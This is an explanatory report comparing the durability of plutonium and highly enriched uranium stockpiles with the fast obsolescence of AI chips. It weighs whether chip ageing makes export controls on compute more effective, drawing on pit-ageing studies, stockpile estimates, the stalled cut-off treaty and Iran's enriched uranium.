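# Lasting fissile stockpiles and ageing AI chips: does hardware turnover make compute easier to control?

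## What is the claim that chips are easier to control because they age?

Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the fissile materials needed to build them. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls in a similar way on AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run AI. Some writers on AI policy think chips are easier to control than fissile material, partly because chips age. Fissile material stays usable in weapons for decades, so a country that stops producing it still has its stockpile. But a chip falls behind newer ones within a few years, so on this view whoever controls the supply of new chips would soon control most of the computing power that matters, without having to track down the old ones.

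### Plutonium and highly enriched uranium

Fissile material can sustain the explosive chain reaction of a nuclear weapon, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. According to the NNSA, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, weapon-makers use two such materials, plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), for the explosive parts of warheads.

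Mined uranium can't fuel a bomb because only 0.72% of it is uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope (atomic variety) that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238 (U-238). Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is uranium that is at least 20% U-235. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, defines weapon-grade uranium as more than 90% U-235. Raising the share is laborious because the two isotopes are chemically identical and differ only slightly in weight. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, where the heavier U-238 moves to the edge, and repeat this thousands of times with thousands of machines, according to the K=1 Project's *Nuclear Weapons 101*.

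Most of that labour comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are U-235. If an enrichment plant lost no U-235, its operators would have to remove about 825 atoms of U-238 to reach the 4% typical of power-station fuel, and fewer than 170 more to reach 90%. This is why the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* warns that a country able to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes can usually make enough for a weapon.

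Plutonium, by contrast, is made in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel turns into plutonium-239. Chemists then separate the plutonium from the used fuel. This step is usually called reprocessing, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear 101* covers it.

Obtaining one of these materials is the hardest step to a bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes it more mildly as "necessary but technically challenging", but analysts also seem to treat it as the hardest step. They gauge how close a country is to a weapon by its "breakout time", the time its existing enrichment plant would need to produce enough HEU for one, although the country would still have to master other technologies to build the weapon.

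### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor designed for machine learning calculations. Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 are examples. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

A handful of chips is far too few to train a leading model. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, on the rather optimistic assumptions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At the same rate, that would take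 the sixteen chips 40 years and 10,000 chips a little over three weeks. Running one copy of a finished model needs only a small amount of compute, but a company with millions of users runs many copies at once, which also takes a large number of chips.

Very few firms can supply AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that sits beside the processor. These figures come from the notes to the draft treaty, which also mention that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), nobody can currently make frontier chips in secret because the factories are too large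 and complex to hide. Ownership is also concentrated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company may hold 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time.

### Stocks and flows

Supply-side control limits who can obtain a technology by controlling its production and sale, rather than its use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, does this for nuclear goods. For chips, the main instrument is the US export licence. The latest tightening, a November 2026 rule, restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It also closes a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented American compute in overseas data centres (Rhodium Group, *Recursive Self-Denial*).

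A control of this kind limits the flow, which is what producers add each year, but not the stock, which is what already exists. If a government bans the sale of new petrol cars, the flow stops at once, but every petrol car already on the road stays there until its owner scraps it. How soon petrol cars disappear depends almost entirely on how long they last. They would be gone quickly if they lasted three years, but the ban would change little in anyone's lifetime if they lasted a century.

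HEU is much like the car that lasts a century. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an expert group whose figures the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium uses in its teaching, estimates the world's stock at 1,245 tonnes, of which 1,100 tonnes are in weapons or available for use in them. A production cut-off would stop new HEU from being made but leave this stock in place.

### How chips came to be compared with uranium

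AI governance researchers were using the comparison by early 2023. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, began with a problem governments faced at the start of the nuclear age. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in another configuration, bomb fuel. Similarly, the same chips can train a useful model or a dangerous one. States dealt with the centrifuges through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Shavit proposed an equivalent in which chips log traces of their activity and inspectors check a random sample. A month later Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, drew on nuclear inspection to work out how agreements on AI training might be verified.

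Shavit's scheme also had to deal with the hundreds of thousands of chips that dealers had already sold. Many lacked the security features it needed, and governments might not be able to locate them. He suggested that the importance of these older chips "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper circuits. This is an early, hedged version of the argument from ageing.

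An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the supply chains of uranium and AI chips. Uranium ore is mined, processed and enriched to a low or high level. Manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models below or above some level of capability. Chips seem easier to control in that some steps in their supply chain have only one supplier, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Uranium is easier to detect because it is radioactive and instruments at a border can pick it up. The most serious difference Sastry and colleagues find is that a trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with moderate skill who gets a copy can skip the training. Knowledge of bomb design is just as easy to copy, but it has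 often not been enough to make a country a nuclear power.

Their comparison does not consider durability, but they remark in a footnote that chips are where the process happens, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. If that is right, the counterpart of enriched uranium is the trained model, and model files do not wear out. The ageing of chips would then reduce a country's ability to train its next model and to run many copies of the ones it has, but it would not affect the models themselves.

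By 2025 the comparison had become a policy slogan. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the main goal of compute security is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They mean licences for every sale, notice of every resale, and enough inspectors to check that chips are where their owners declared them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further in January 2026, telling an interviewer that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

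### Belfield's argument from ageing

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and one of Sastry's co-authors, argues that ageing makes export controls on chips more effective, a point missing from the appendix. He proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement", an NPT for chips, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safety standards. Refusal would put little pressure on a state that already had a large stockpile, but Belfield argues that "state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile". He says technical improvement makes each generation obsolete within years or even months, so companies have to keep buying to stay competitive, and a seller who withholds new chips shuts them out of the frontier.

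A chip can age by breaking or by becoming too slow for tasks that keep growing, and Belfield means the second. He thinks a training run might take 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030, a 10,000-fold rise over GPT-4 that current trends also imply, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The 10,000 H100s that could train GPT-4 in three weeks would need more than 600 years for that run, even if none of them failed. By contrast, the amount of plutonium that a warhead needs does not go up when a rival makes more.

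The claim is that cutting off new chips lowers a holder's standing in AI within a few years, with no need to find or seize the chips it already has, whereas cutting off fissile material leaves a nuclear power about as well armed as before. Belfield makes this argument in a few sentences, without giving figures for how long chips stay useful or considering what the owner of a very large number of old chips could do with them. He acknowledges assuming that larger training runs will keep producing better models. If they stopped doing so, or if developers found much more efficient methods, he thinks the case for his institutions would be far weaker.

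The 2025 treaty allows chip sales between members more readily than sales of chip-making equipment, on the grounds that chips typically last only a few years in use while a factory goes on producing them. Hendrycks and colleagues seem less sure that old chips stop mattering. They want officials to verify that any chip its owner declares obsolete is decommissioned and not quietly resold. There would be little reason for this check if obsolete chips were harmless.

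### The case against the nuclear comparison

Some critics think the whole framework is a mistake. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues this partly on the grounds that AI is a general technology with mostly commercial uses and is not in itself a weapon. That may be a good reason to dislike nuclear-style control of chips, but it has no bearing on whether such control would work.

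The commentary's point about access matters more here. It argues that AI has no input that suppliers can keep from others as reliably as plutonium or enriched uranium. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, predicts that Chinese firms will eventually match today's leading manufacturers, and notes that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. On this view, export controls provide a temporary lead. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, similarly concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Sastry and colleagues make a similar concession in suggesting that compute policy may determine when, but not whether, others gain a capability. Belfield's argument can withstand small-scale smuggling, but it fails if the excluded country can make good chips for itself, because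 other countries can then no longer withhold its supply of new chips.

The paper also objects to the comparison because a nuclear weapon's value is all or nothing, since even the oldest and crudest bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises and falls with performance. But this difference supports part of Belfield's case. Old chips lose value because their owners need to outperform others, which countries with old bombs don't need to do. The difference also weakens Belfield's case, because if value is a matter of degree, a three-year-old chip has lost only some of its value.

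In April 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jensen Huang* episode, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, called enriched uranium "a lousy analogy" for chips. He argued that training is a parallel task, so a country with abundant electricity can use four or ten times as many older chips. He added that developers had trained most of the models then in use on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States and that its chips were far slower at moving data to and from memory. Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips, and his claim that China already had plenty of compute fits badly with Patel's quotes from Chinese developers who said they were short of it. Still, using more chips can make up for using worse ones, as far as electricity, networking and the supply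 of old chips allow.

Belfield's claim therefore depends on the answers to three questions. How long does each stock last before the material or the chip fails, and how long before it is no longer worth using? How does a cut-off affect the holder of a stock, both in absolute terms and relative to rivals who are still buying? And how far can holders stretch what they have by stockpiling before the cut-off, buying second-hand, repairing what breaks, or running old chips in greater numbers as Huang proposed?

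## How long do plutonium and highly enriched uranium stay usable?

Belfield's argument depends on fissile material lasting much longer than chips, and the claim about fissile material is well supported. Plutonium and uranium are radioactive, so their atoms gradually turn into other elements, but the isotopes that matter most in weapons decay very slowly. The half-life, the time in which half the atoms decay, is about 704 million years for U-235 and about 24,100 years for plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapon-grade plutonium.

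The fraction left after *t* years is (1/2)<sup>t/T</sup>, where *T* is the half-life. For plutonium-239 after 50 years this is (1/2)<sup>50/24,100</sup>, or 0.9986. A country that stopped making plutonium in 1976 would still have 99.86% of its plutonium-239 in 2026.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 704 million years | 99.999995% |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 years | 99.86% |
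| Plutonium-241 | 14.4 years | 9% |

Plutonium-241 is the exception. It forms in the reactor along with plutonium-239, and *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) puts its share of the plutonium alloy in American warheads at about 0.5%. It decays into americium-241, which splits less readily and gives off gamma rays. A kilogram of the alloy starts with about 5 grams of plutonium-241, and after 50 years more than 4 grams have become americium. Americium-241 has a half-life of about 430 years, so the amount of americium peaks after roughly 70 years and then slowly falls.

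People who work with old plutonium therefore need more shielding than those who work with fresh plutonium. But losing half a percent of the material does not make it useless, and chemists can remove the americium. The problem is worse with plutonium from power-station fuel, because a tenth or more of that plutonium can be plutonium-241.

Hemley and colleagues estimate that a warhead's plutonium would last several hundred to over a thousand years if decay were the only thing that aged it.

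### How the core of a warhead ages

The plutonium in a warhead also has to keep its shape and strength, which is harder than staying fissile. It sits in the pit, a sphere or shell that conventional explosives crush until a chain reaction can start. In a hydrogen bomb, the energy from this first stage, the primary, sets off a larger second stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*, the second stage fails completely if the primary produces too little energy. Weapon designers therefore worry about small changes in the metal.

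Plutonium changes mainly because of its own radiation. When a plutonium-239 atom decays, it shoots out a helium nucleus and recoils as an atom of U-235, which knocks thousands of neighbouring atoms out of place. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012), each atom in the metal moves about once every ten years on average. About 90% of the displaced atoms slip back within a fraction of a second. The rest leave gaps and misplaced atoms in the crystal, and the helium collects in tiny bubbles.

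Researchers had two main fears about this damage. The metal might change from the form used in pits, which a little gallium stabilises, into a denser and more brittle one. It might also undergo void swelling, in which radiation-damaged metal changes little for years and then suddenly starts to expand. Corrosion is a separate problem. In its press release *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006), the NNSA listed corrosion and the deterioration of the explosives among the other things that can age a warhead.

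Uranium parts suffer much less from their own radiation than plutonium parts do, because a U-235 atom is about 29,000 times less likely to decay in a given year than a plutonium-239 atom. Corrosion is a bigger concern for uranium parts.

The United States no longer tests warheads by exploding them, so it has had to study ageing in other ways. In 1997 the Department of Energy assigned Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design the country's warheads, to study how plutonium pits age. They compared samples from pits that were 15 to 44 years old with plutonium they had artificially aged to the equivalent of 65 years. They also reviewed records of underground tests that had used pits of various ages, and ran computer simulations of aged primaries exploding. In late 2006 they announced that pits would last at least 85 years, which was 25 to 40 years longer than earlier estimates.

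JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed this work in its report *Pit Lifetime*. The 85-year figure comes from the laboratories, though some accounts credit it to JASON. JASON concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had proposed or begun fixes for the others.

A pit's lifetime depends on the weapon as much as on the metal. The laboratories estimate a margin M, which is how far a primary's expected performance exceeds the minimum needed to set off the second stage. They also estimate the uncertainty U in their calculations. A pit reaches the end of its life when M falls to U. In the simplest case, where ageing reduces the margin by a known amount S each year and the uncertainty stays the same, the lifetime is (M − U)/S.

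As an invented example, suppose the margin starts at 10, the uncertainty is 5 and the margin falls by 0.05 a year. The pit then lasts 100 years. A design with a starting margin of 6 would last only 20 years with identical plutonium. Hemley and colleagues likewise attribute the shortest assessed weapon lives mostly to the small margins those weapons had when new.

By 2012 Livermore had extended the tests to plutonium with damage equivalent to 150 years of ageing. Its researchers had mixed 7.5% of plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 87 years, into some samples, so that damage built up 16 times faster than in ordinary weapon-grade plutonium. They kept these samples warmer to speed up the healing too. The oldest reached the 150-year level after about 11 years. The researchers found no void swelling, and the helium bubbles had stopped growing at 1 to 2 nanometres across. They expected a pit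 to swell by only about 0.25% in a century.

This is good evidence that the metal stays intact, but weaker evidence that a 150-year-old warhead would work. The strength tests pulled the samples apart slowly, and JASON had already warned in its review that the relevance of such tests to an implosion was unclear. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, argued from the Livermore results that the country did not need a new pit factory. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the other weapons laboratory, objected in *Los Alamos Talking points* that the group's reading went "well beyond the actual data".

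JASON returned to the subject in a short letter of November 2019, which NNSA (2020) passed on to the Senate. The group saw no "impending issues" for the stockpile but gave no lifetime figure. It criticised the laboratories for giving ageing studies too little priority over the previous decade, and noted that their computer codes might not be valid for very old pits. It urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible, since building the factories would take years and some pits in the stockpile would be 80 years old by then.

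The most recent assessment, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is more reassuring. The government has released only a summary, which concludes that the plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly". Earlier tests had found no effects of age that mattered for performance. Researchers have seen some effects since 2010, but JASON judges that these do not call present performance into question. It expects updated estimates for each type of weapon by 2030. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, thinks the finding may complicate the government's case for producing pits on a large scale, although JASON still wants the country to be able to make them.

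### Recasting an old pit

Even if a pit failed after 85 or 100 years, its owner would still have the plutonium and could melt, purify and recast it. Plutonium-239 decays mostly into U-235, but the amount is too small to matter, and chemists can remove it.

Governments already count on old fissile material staying usable. The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons in the late 1980s, yet Los Alamos produced 31 new pits for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011, according to Liang. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), reports that France has said it will make new weapons, as needed, from the material it recovered when it cut its arsenal in the 1990s. By contrast, the owner of a dead processor can't melt it down to make a working one.

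Recasting requires a factory, however, which is a weak point for a nuclear power that has let its own close. Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made American pits during the Cold War, stopped production in 1989. The US now plans to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The baseline cost of the South Carolina plant's main building alone is $23.5 billion (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026). The NNSA expects to complete the plant between late 2031 and mid-2035, but congressional auditors found that some of the agency's staff doubted this. A country in this position could run short of good pits for some years even if it had tonnes of good plutonium.

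### How much there is

IPFM's latest estimates are for the start of 2025. In tonnes, they are:

| Material | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 1,100 | 140 | 1,240 |
| Separated plutonium | 140 | 430 | 570 |

These figures leave out the much larger amount of plutonium still inside used reactor fuel.

Russia has about 88 tonnes of weapons plutonium and the United States has 38.4. France has about 6 tonnes, Britain 3.2 and China about 3, while no other country has as much as one tonne. Most of the 430 tonnes of civilian plutonium belongs to Britain (116.8), Russia (116.1) and France (99.5). Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4 tonnes.

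IPFM puts material in the "not available" column if a country produced it outside a weapons programme or has undertaken not to use it in weapons. The 140 tonnes of HEU in that column include fuel for naval reactors, which is military but does not go into bombs, and American HEU that is waiting for dilution. The United States has 49.4 tonnes of plutonium in the column, most of it still in the form of weapon parts. International inspectors or other outside monitors cover only 165 of the 430 tonnes of plutonium. A government that changed its mind could make much of the rest available for weapons.

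Radioactive decay is too slow to reduce these stocks noticeably on any timescale that matters to policy. Each year it removes a little over one gram of U-235 from the world's HEU and about 4 kilograms of plutonium-239 from the 140 tonnes of weapons plutonium, roughly one warhead's worth. India, Pakistan and probably Israel are still adding to their military stocks. Between 2023 and 2024, Britain's civilian plutonium did not change and Russia's rose from 64.9 to 66.1 tonnes, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

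### Turning 500 tonnes of Russian HEU into fuel

The largest reduction so far came from a purchase. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia inherited far more HEU than it needed. The idea of diluting the excess and selling it as reactor fuel arose in 1991. Timbie, a State Department adviser, calls the concept "deceptively simple". In February 1993 the two governments agreed that the United States would buy the fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian HEU over 20 years, a deal known as Megatons to Megawatts.

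Russia took the HEU from dismantled warheads and military stores, converted the metal into a different chemical form and then diluted it. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013), 475.2 tonnes of HEU had become 13,723 tonnes of reactor fuel material when the work was 95% complete, or about 29 tonnes for each tonne of HEU. A tonne of HEU at 90% contains 900 kilograms of U-235. The Russian plants mixed it with 28 tonnes of uranium that they had enriched to about 1.5%, which added another 420 kilograms. The resulting 29 tonnes contained 1,320 kilograms of U-235, or about 4.6%, which is suitable for a power station.

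Russia shipped the diluted uranium to Paducah, Kentucky, where the first delivery arrived in June 1995. The United States Enrichment Corporation, a government company that Washington later privatised, bought the material and sold it to power companies. It paid Russia more than $8 billion in cash for the enrichment work that had gone into the fuel, and gave Russia as much natural uranium as making the fuel from scratch would have required. Russia then sold this natural uranium to Western firms. Centrus' *Megatons to Megawatts*, an account by the corporation's successor, values the programme at more than $12 billion and emphasises that it cost taxpayers nothing.

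The last shipment arrived in December 2013. By then the 500 tonnes of HEU, enough for about 20,000 warheads, had become more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel material, which supplied roughly half of American nuclear electricity from 1995 on, according to Power Magazine. At the same 25 kilograms per warhead, the 1,100 tonnes of HEU still in weapons or available for them would be enough for about 44,000 more.

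Dilution by itself did not destroy any U-235, and a country that kept uranium at 4.6% could re-enrich it to weapon grade with a small part of the original effort. Sending the uranium abroad and splitting it in reactors put it permanently out of reach.

### Why the plutonium is still there

The two governments tried to do something similar with plutonium. Under the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, signed in 2000 and amended in 2010, each was to dispose of 34 tonnes that it no longer needed for defence. Russia would burn its share in breeder reactors, and the United States would turn its share into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, for ordinary power stations.

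Disposing of plutonium was much less economical than disposing of HEU. Power stations can use diluted HEU in place of the fuel they already buy. Plutonium fuel needs a special factory with heavy protection for the workers and costs more to make than uranium fuel, so governments have to pay to get rid of the material. The American factory, at Savannah River, ran far over budget. The United States decided, without Russia's consent, to dilute its plutonium with other material and bury it in New Mexico instead. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions", and IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) attributes the suspension largely to the dispute over this change.

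In October 2025 President Putin signed a law ending Russia's participation. Most accounts give 2011 as the year the agreement took effect, but IPFM argues that it never legally did because Russia did not publish the law ratifying it. Either way, Putin's 2016 decree forbidding the use of Russia's share in weapons appears to remain in force. Another decree could reverse it, but Russia has little reason to do so because it has 88 tonnes of other plutonium available for weapons.

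According to IDA (2019), a defence research institute, the government body that oversees the American arsenal accepted a plan in May 2018 to convert the unfinished fuel factory into the South Carolina pit plant, which would produce at least 50 pits a year. The government began the building to get rid of weapons plutonium, but it will now be used to shape plutonium for new weapons.

The United States has also changed its plans for the surplus itself. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting and burying the plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to look for ways to use it as fuel (Department of Energy, 2026). In October 2025 the department offered 19.7 tonnes to industry. In May 2026 it began negotiations with five companies, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear, which would themselves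 have to pay for the processing plants.

Critics think transferring plutonium to private companies would make weapons material harder to keep safe. Clarke (2026), in *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*, reports a letter from three Democratic members of Congress who see a contradiction in discouraging other countries from separating plutonium while handing it to private firms at home. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, warned that the policy could encourage countries without nuclear weapons to develop technologies useful for making them. Talks on the transfer were still under way in late June 2026. *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that in September, lawyers for two campaign groups and a resident near Savannah River demanded that the government carry out a public environmental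 review of the plan.

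## What happens to nuclear agreements when production stops but the stock remains?

Fissile material decays very slowly, and governments have disposed of only part of it. An agreement to stop making it would therefore leave each country with roughly the stock it had when production ended. This would cap arsenals and also preserve the ranking of the nuclear powers.

Suppose State A has 1,000 kilograms of weapons plutonium and State B has 100, enough for 250 and 25 warheads at 4 kilograms each. If both stop production in 2026, decay will reduce A's stock to 998.6 kilograms and B's to 99.9 by 2076. The ratio stays at ten to one because both stocks decay by the same fraction. The table compares this with two cases in which the states keep producing (ignoring decay, which would change little).

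| Over 50 years | A's stock | B's stock | Ratio | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 999 kg | 100 kg | 10 to 1 | 899 kg |
| Each makes 20 kg a year | 2,000 kg | 1,100 kg | 1.8 to 1 | 900 kg |
| A makes 50 kg a year, B makes 20 kg | 3,500 kg | 1,100 kg | 3.2 to 1 | 2,400 kg |

A cut-off removes B's chance to catch up, but whether B is worse off depends on what it wants. If it cares about the ratio between the stockpiles, it does better in both of the cases where production continues. If it cares about A's lead in kilograms, the third case is by far the worst. If it only wants enough warheads to deter an attack, it may prefer to keep producing until it has them, whatever A does.

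Cutting stocks removes the imbalance only if A gives up a larger share than B. If each gave up half its plutonium, A would still have ten times as much as B.

Actual stockpiles are similarly lopsided. According to CISS (2026), a Pakistani research institute, the United States complained at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, that China was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. The other four, Russia, the United States, France and Britain, hold about 136 of the world's 140 tonnes of weapons plutonium, so they have given up little by stopping. At 4 kilograms per warhead, the American stock could supply about 9,600 warheads and China's 3 tonnes about 750. These are rough upper limits for plutonium alone, but they show why a universal cut-off would suit the United States better than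 China.

### The cut-off treaty that nobody has negotiated

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. Such a treaty would mostly affect nine countries, because nearly all the others have already promised under the NPT not to make nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections of their nuclear material.

The Conference on Disarmament asked Gerald Shannon, Canada's ambassador, to find terms for starting talks on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. Members disagreed over whether it should also cover existing stocks. In March 1995 Shannon reported that they had agreed to negotiate a production ban, on the understanding that any delegation could raise past production during the talks. This compromise, known as the Shannon mandate, postponed the main disagreement, which came back each time members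 tried to start negotiating. A negotiating committee met for a few weeks in 1998 and lapsed. In May 2009 the Conference adopted a programme of work that included the treaty, but Pakistan then blocked its implementation.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, states that want the proposed treaty to ban only production tend to call it a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, while those that want it to include stocks tend to call it a Fissile Material Treaty.

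Pakistan is the main opponent of a treaty that bans only production. According to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, Pakistan's position is that a treaty without verified elimination of stocks would be discriminatory and do nothing for disarmament. Its greatest concern is India. Both countries have well under a tonne of plutonium made specifically for weapons, but India also has several tonnes that it separated from power-station fuel and keeps outside international inspection. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules, allowing it to import uranium for power stations. Pakistan argues that this frees India's own uranium for weapons. If production stopped now, India would keep the extra plutonium and Pakistan could not match it.

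*Arms control crossroads*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, argues that a treaty covering only production would freeze the existing imbalance and "institutionalise asymmetry". The *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, from Pakistan's mission to the UN in Geneva, says a production cap is "cost free" for the states proposing it, which resist including "thousands of tonnes" of existing material. The tonnage is somewhat exaggerated, since IPFM's estimates come to about 1,800 tonnes even with civilian plutonium and naval fuel included. The "cost free" claim is fair for the four powers with moratoriums. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a Pakistani delegate proposed to the UN that the nuclear powers end production and eliminate all their stocks through one treaty.

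Twelve countries that want negotiations to begin immediately have formed the Friends of the FMCT. The United Nations' *The Friends of Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Ministerial Meeting* lists them as Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Britain and the United States. Those who favour a cut-off first usually reply to Pakistan that the Shannon mandate already lets it raise stocks once talks begin, and that waiting for agreement on stocks leaves both production and stocks unlimited. Inspectors would also find it much easier to confirm that a plant has shut down than how much material a country made over 50 years.

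This reply is strongest where the larger producer would otherwise pull further ahead, as State A does in the table's third row, and weaker where the smaller state is catching up. Pakistan has added plutonium reactors at Khushab, its main production site, since it blocked the talks, so delay has brought it practical benefits as well as being a matter of principle. But its doubts about what would happen to stocks after a cut-off are reasonable, because once production had stopped, the states with the largest stocks would have what they wanted and little reason to bargain over existing material.

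In 2010, Brazil suggested a compromise, a framework agreement with one protocol banning production and another dealing with existing material. The two issues would advance together, but members could still disagree about the second protocol for as long as they have about the treaty.

The Conference works by consensus, so any one member can block it. In a March 2022 decision, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations. A working paper by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs for the 2026 NPT review conference describes three decades of work on definitions and scope, all of it preparatory. The review conference ended in May without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022, according to Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026).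 In August Pakistan took over the last presidency of the Conference's 2026 session, The Express Tribune (2026) reports. More than 31 years after the Shannon mandate, there is still no draft treaty that members have agreed to discuss.

### Iran's uranium after the strikes

Countries can also end another state's production by force, which creates a different problem with the remaining stock. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. The total also relies on Iran's declarations and estimates from the plants' operating records.

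Most of the work of enrichment comes early, so uranium at 60% is very close to weapon grade. To reach 90%, an ideal plant must remove about 992 U-238 atoms from every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, and by 60% it has already removed 988. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* says Iran's 60% stock would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, by an IAEA yardstick. That stock was 440.9 kilograms, containing about 265 kilograms of U-235, and the agency counts 25 kilograms of U-235 as enough for one weapon. Iran also had 184 kilograms enriched to up to 20% and about 8.4 tonnes at 5% or below.

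Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been running. They also hit the plant at Isfahan that converts uranium from one chemical form to another, which Iran would need to do after enriching the material and before shaping it into a weapon. Iranian officials have said that the damage has stopped enrichment altogether, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

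Iran's 60% enriched uranium probably survived the attacks. The Arms Control Association thinks so, and Dawn reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it is intact. Diplomats have said that Iran kept much of it in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance. The traffic is weak evidence about the uranium, because the vehicles could be there to clear rubble, guard the site or move the material elsewhere, and no inspector has been inside since the attacks.

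A second round of American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026 and damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, among other sites. After three months of war, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's nuclear programme, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*.

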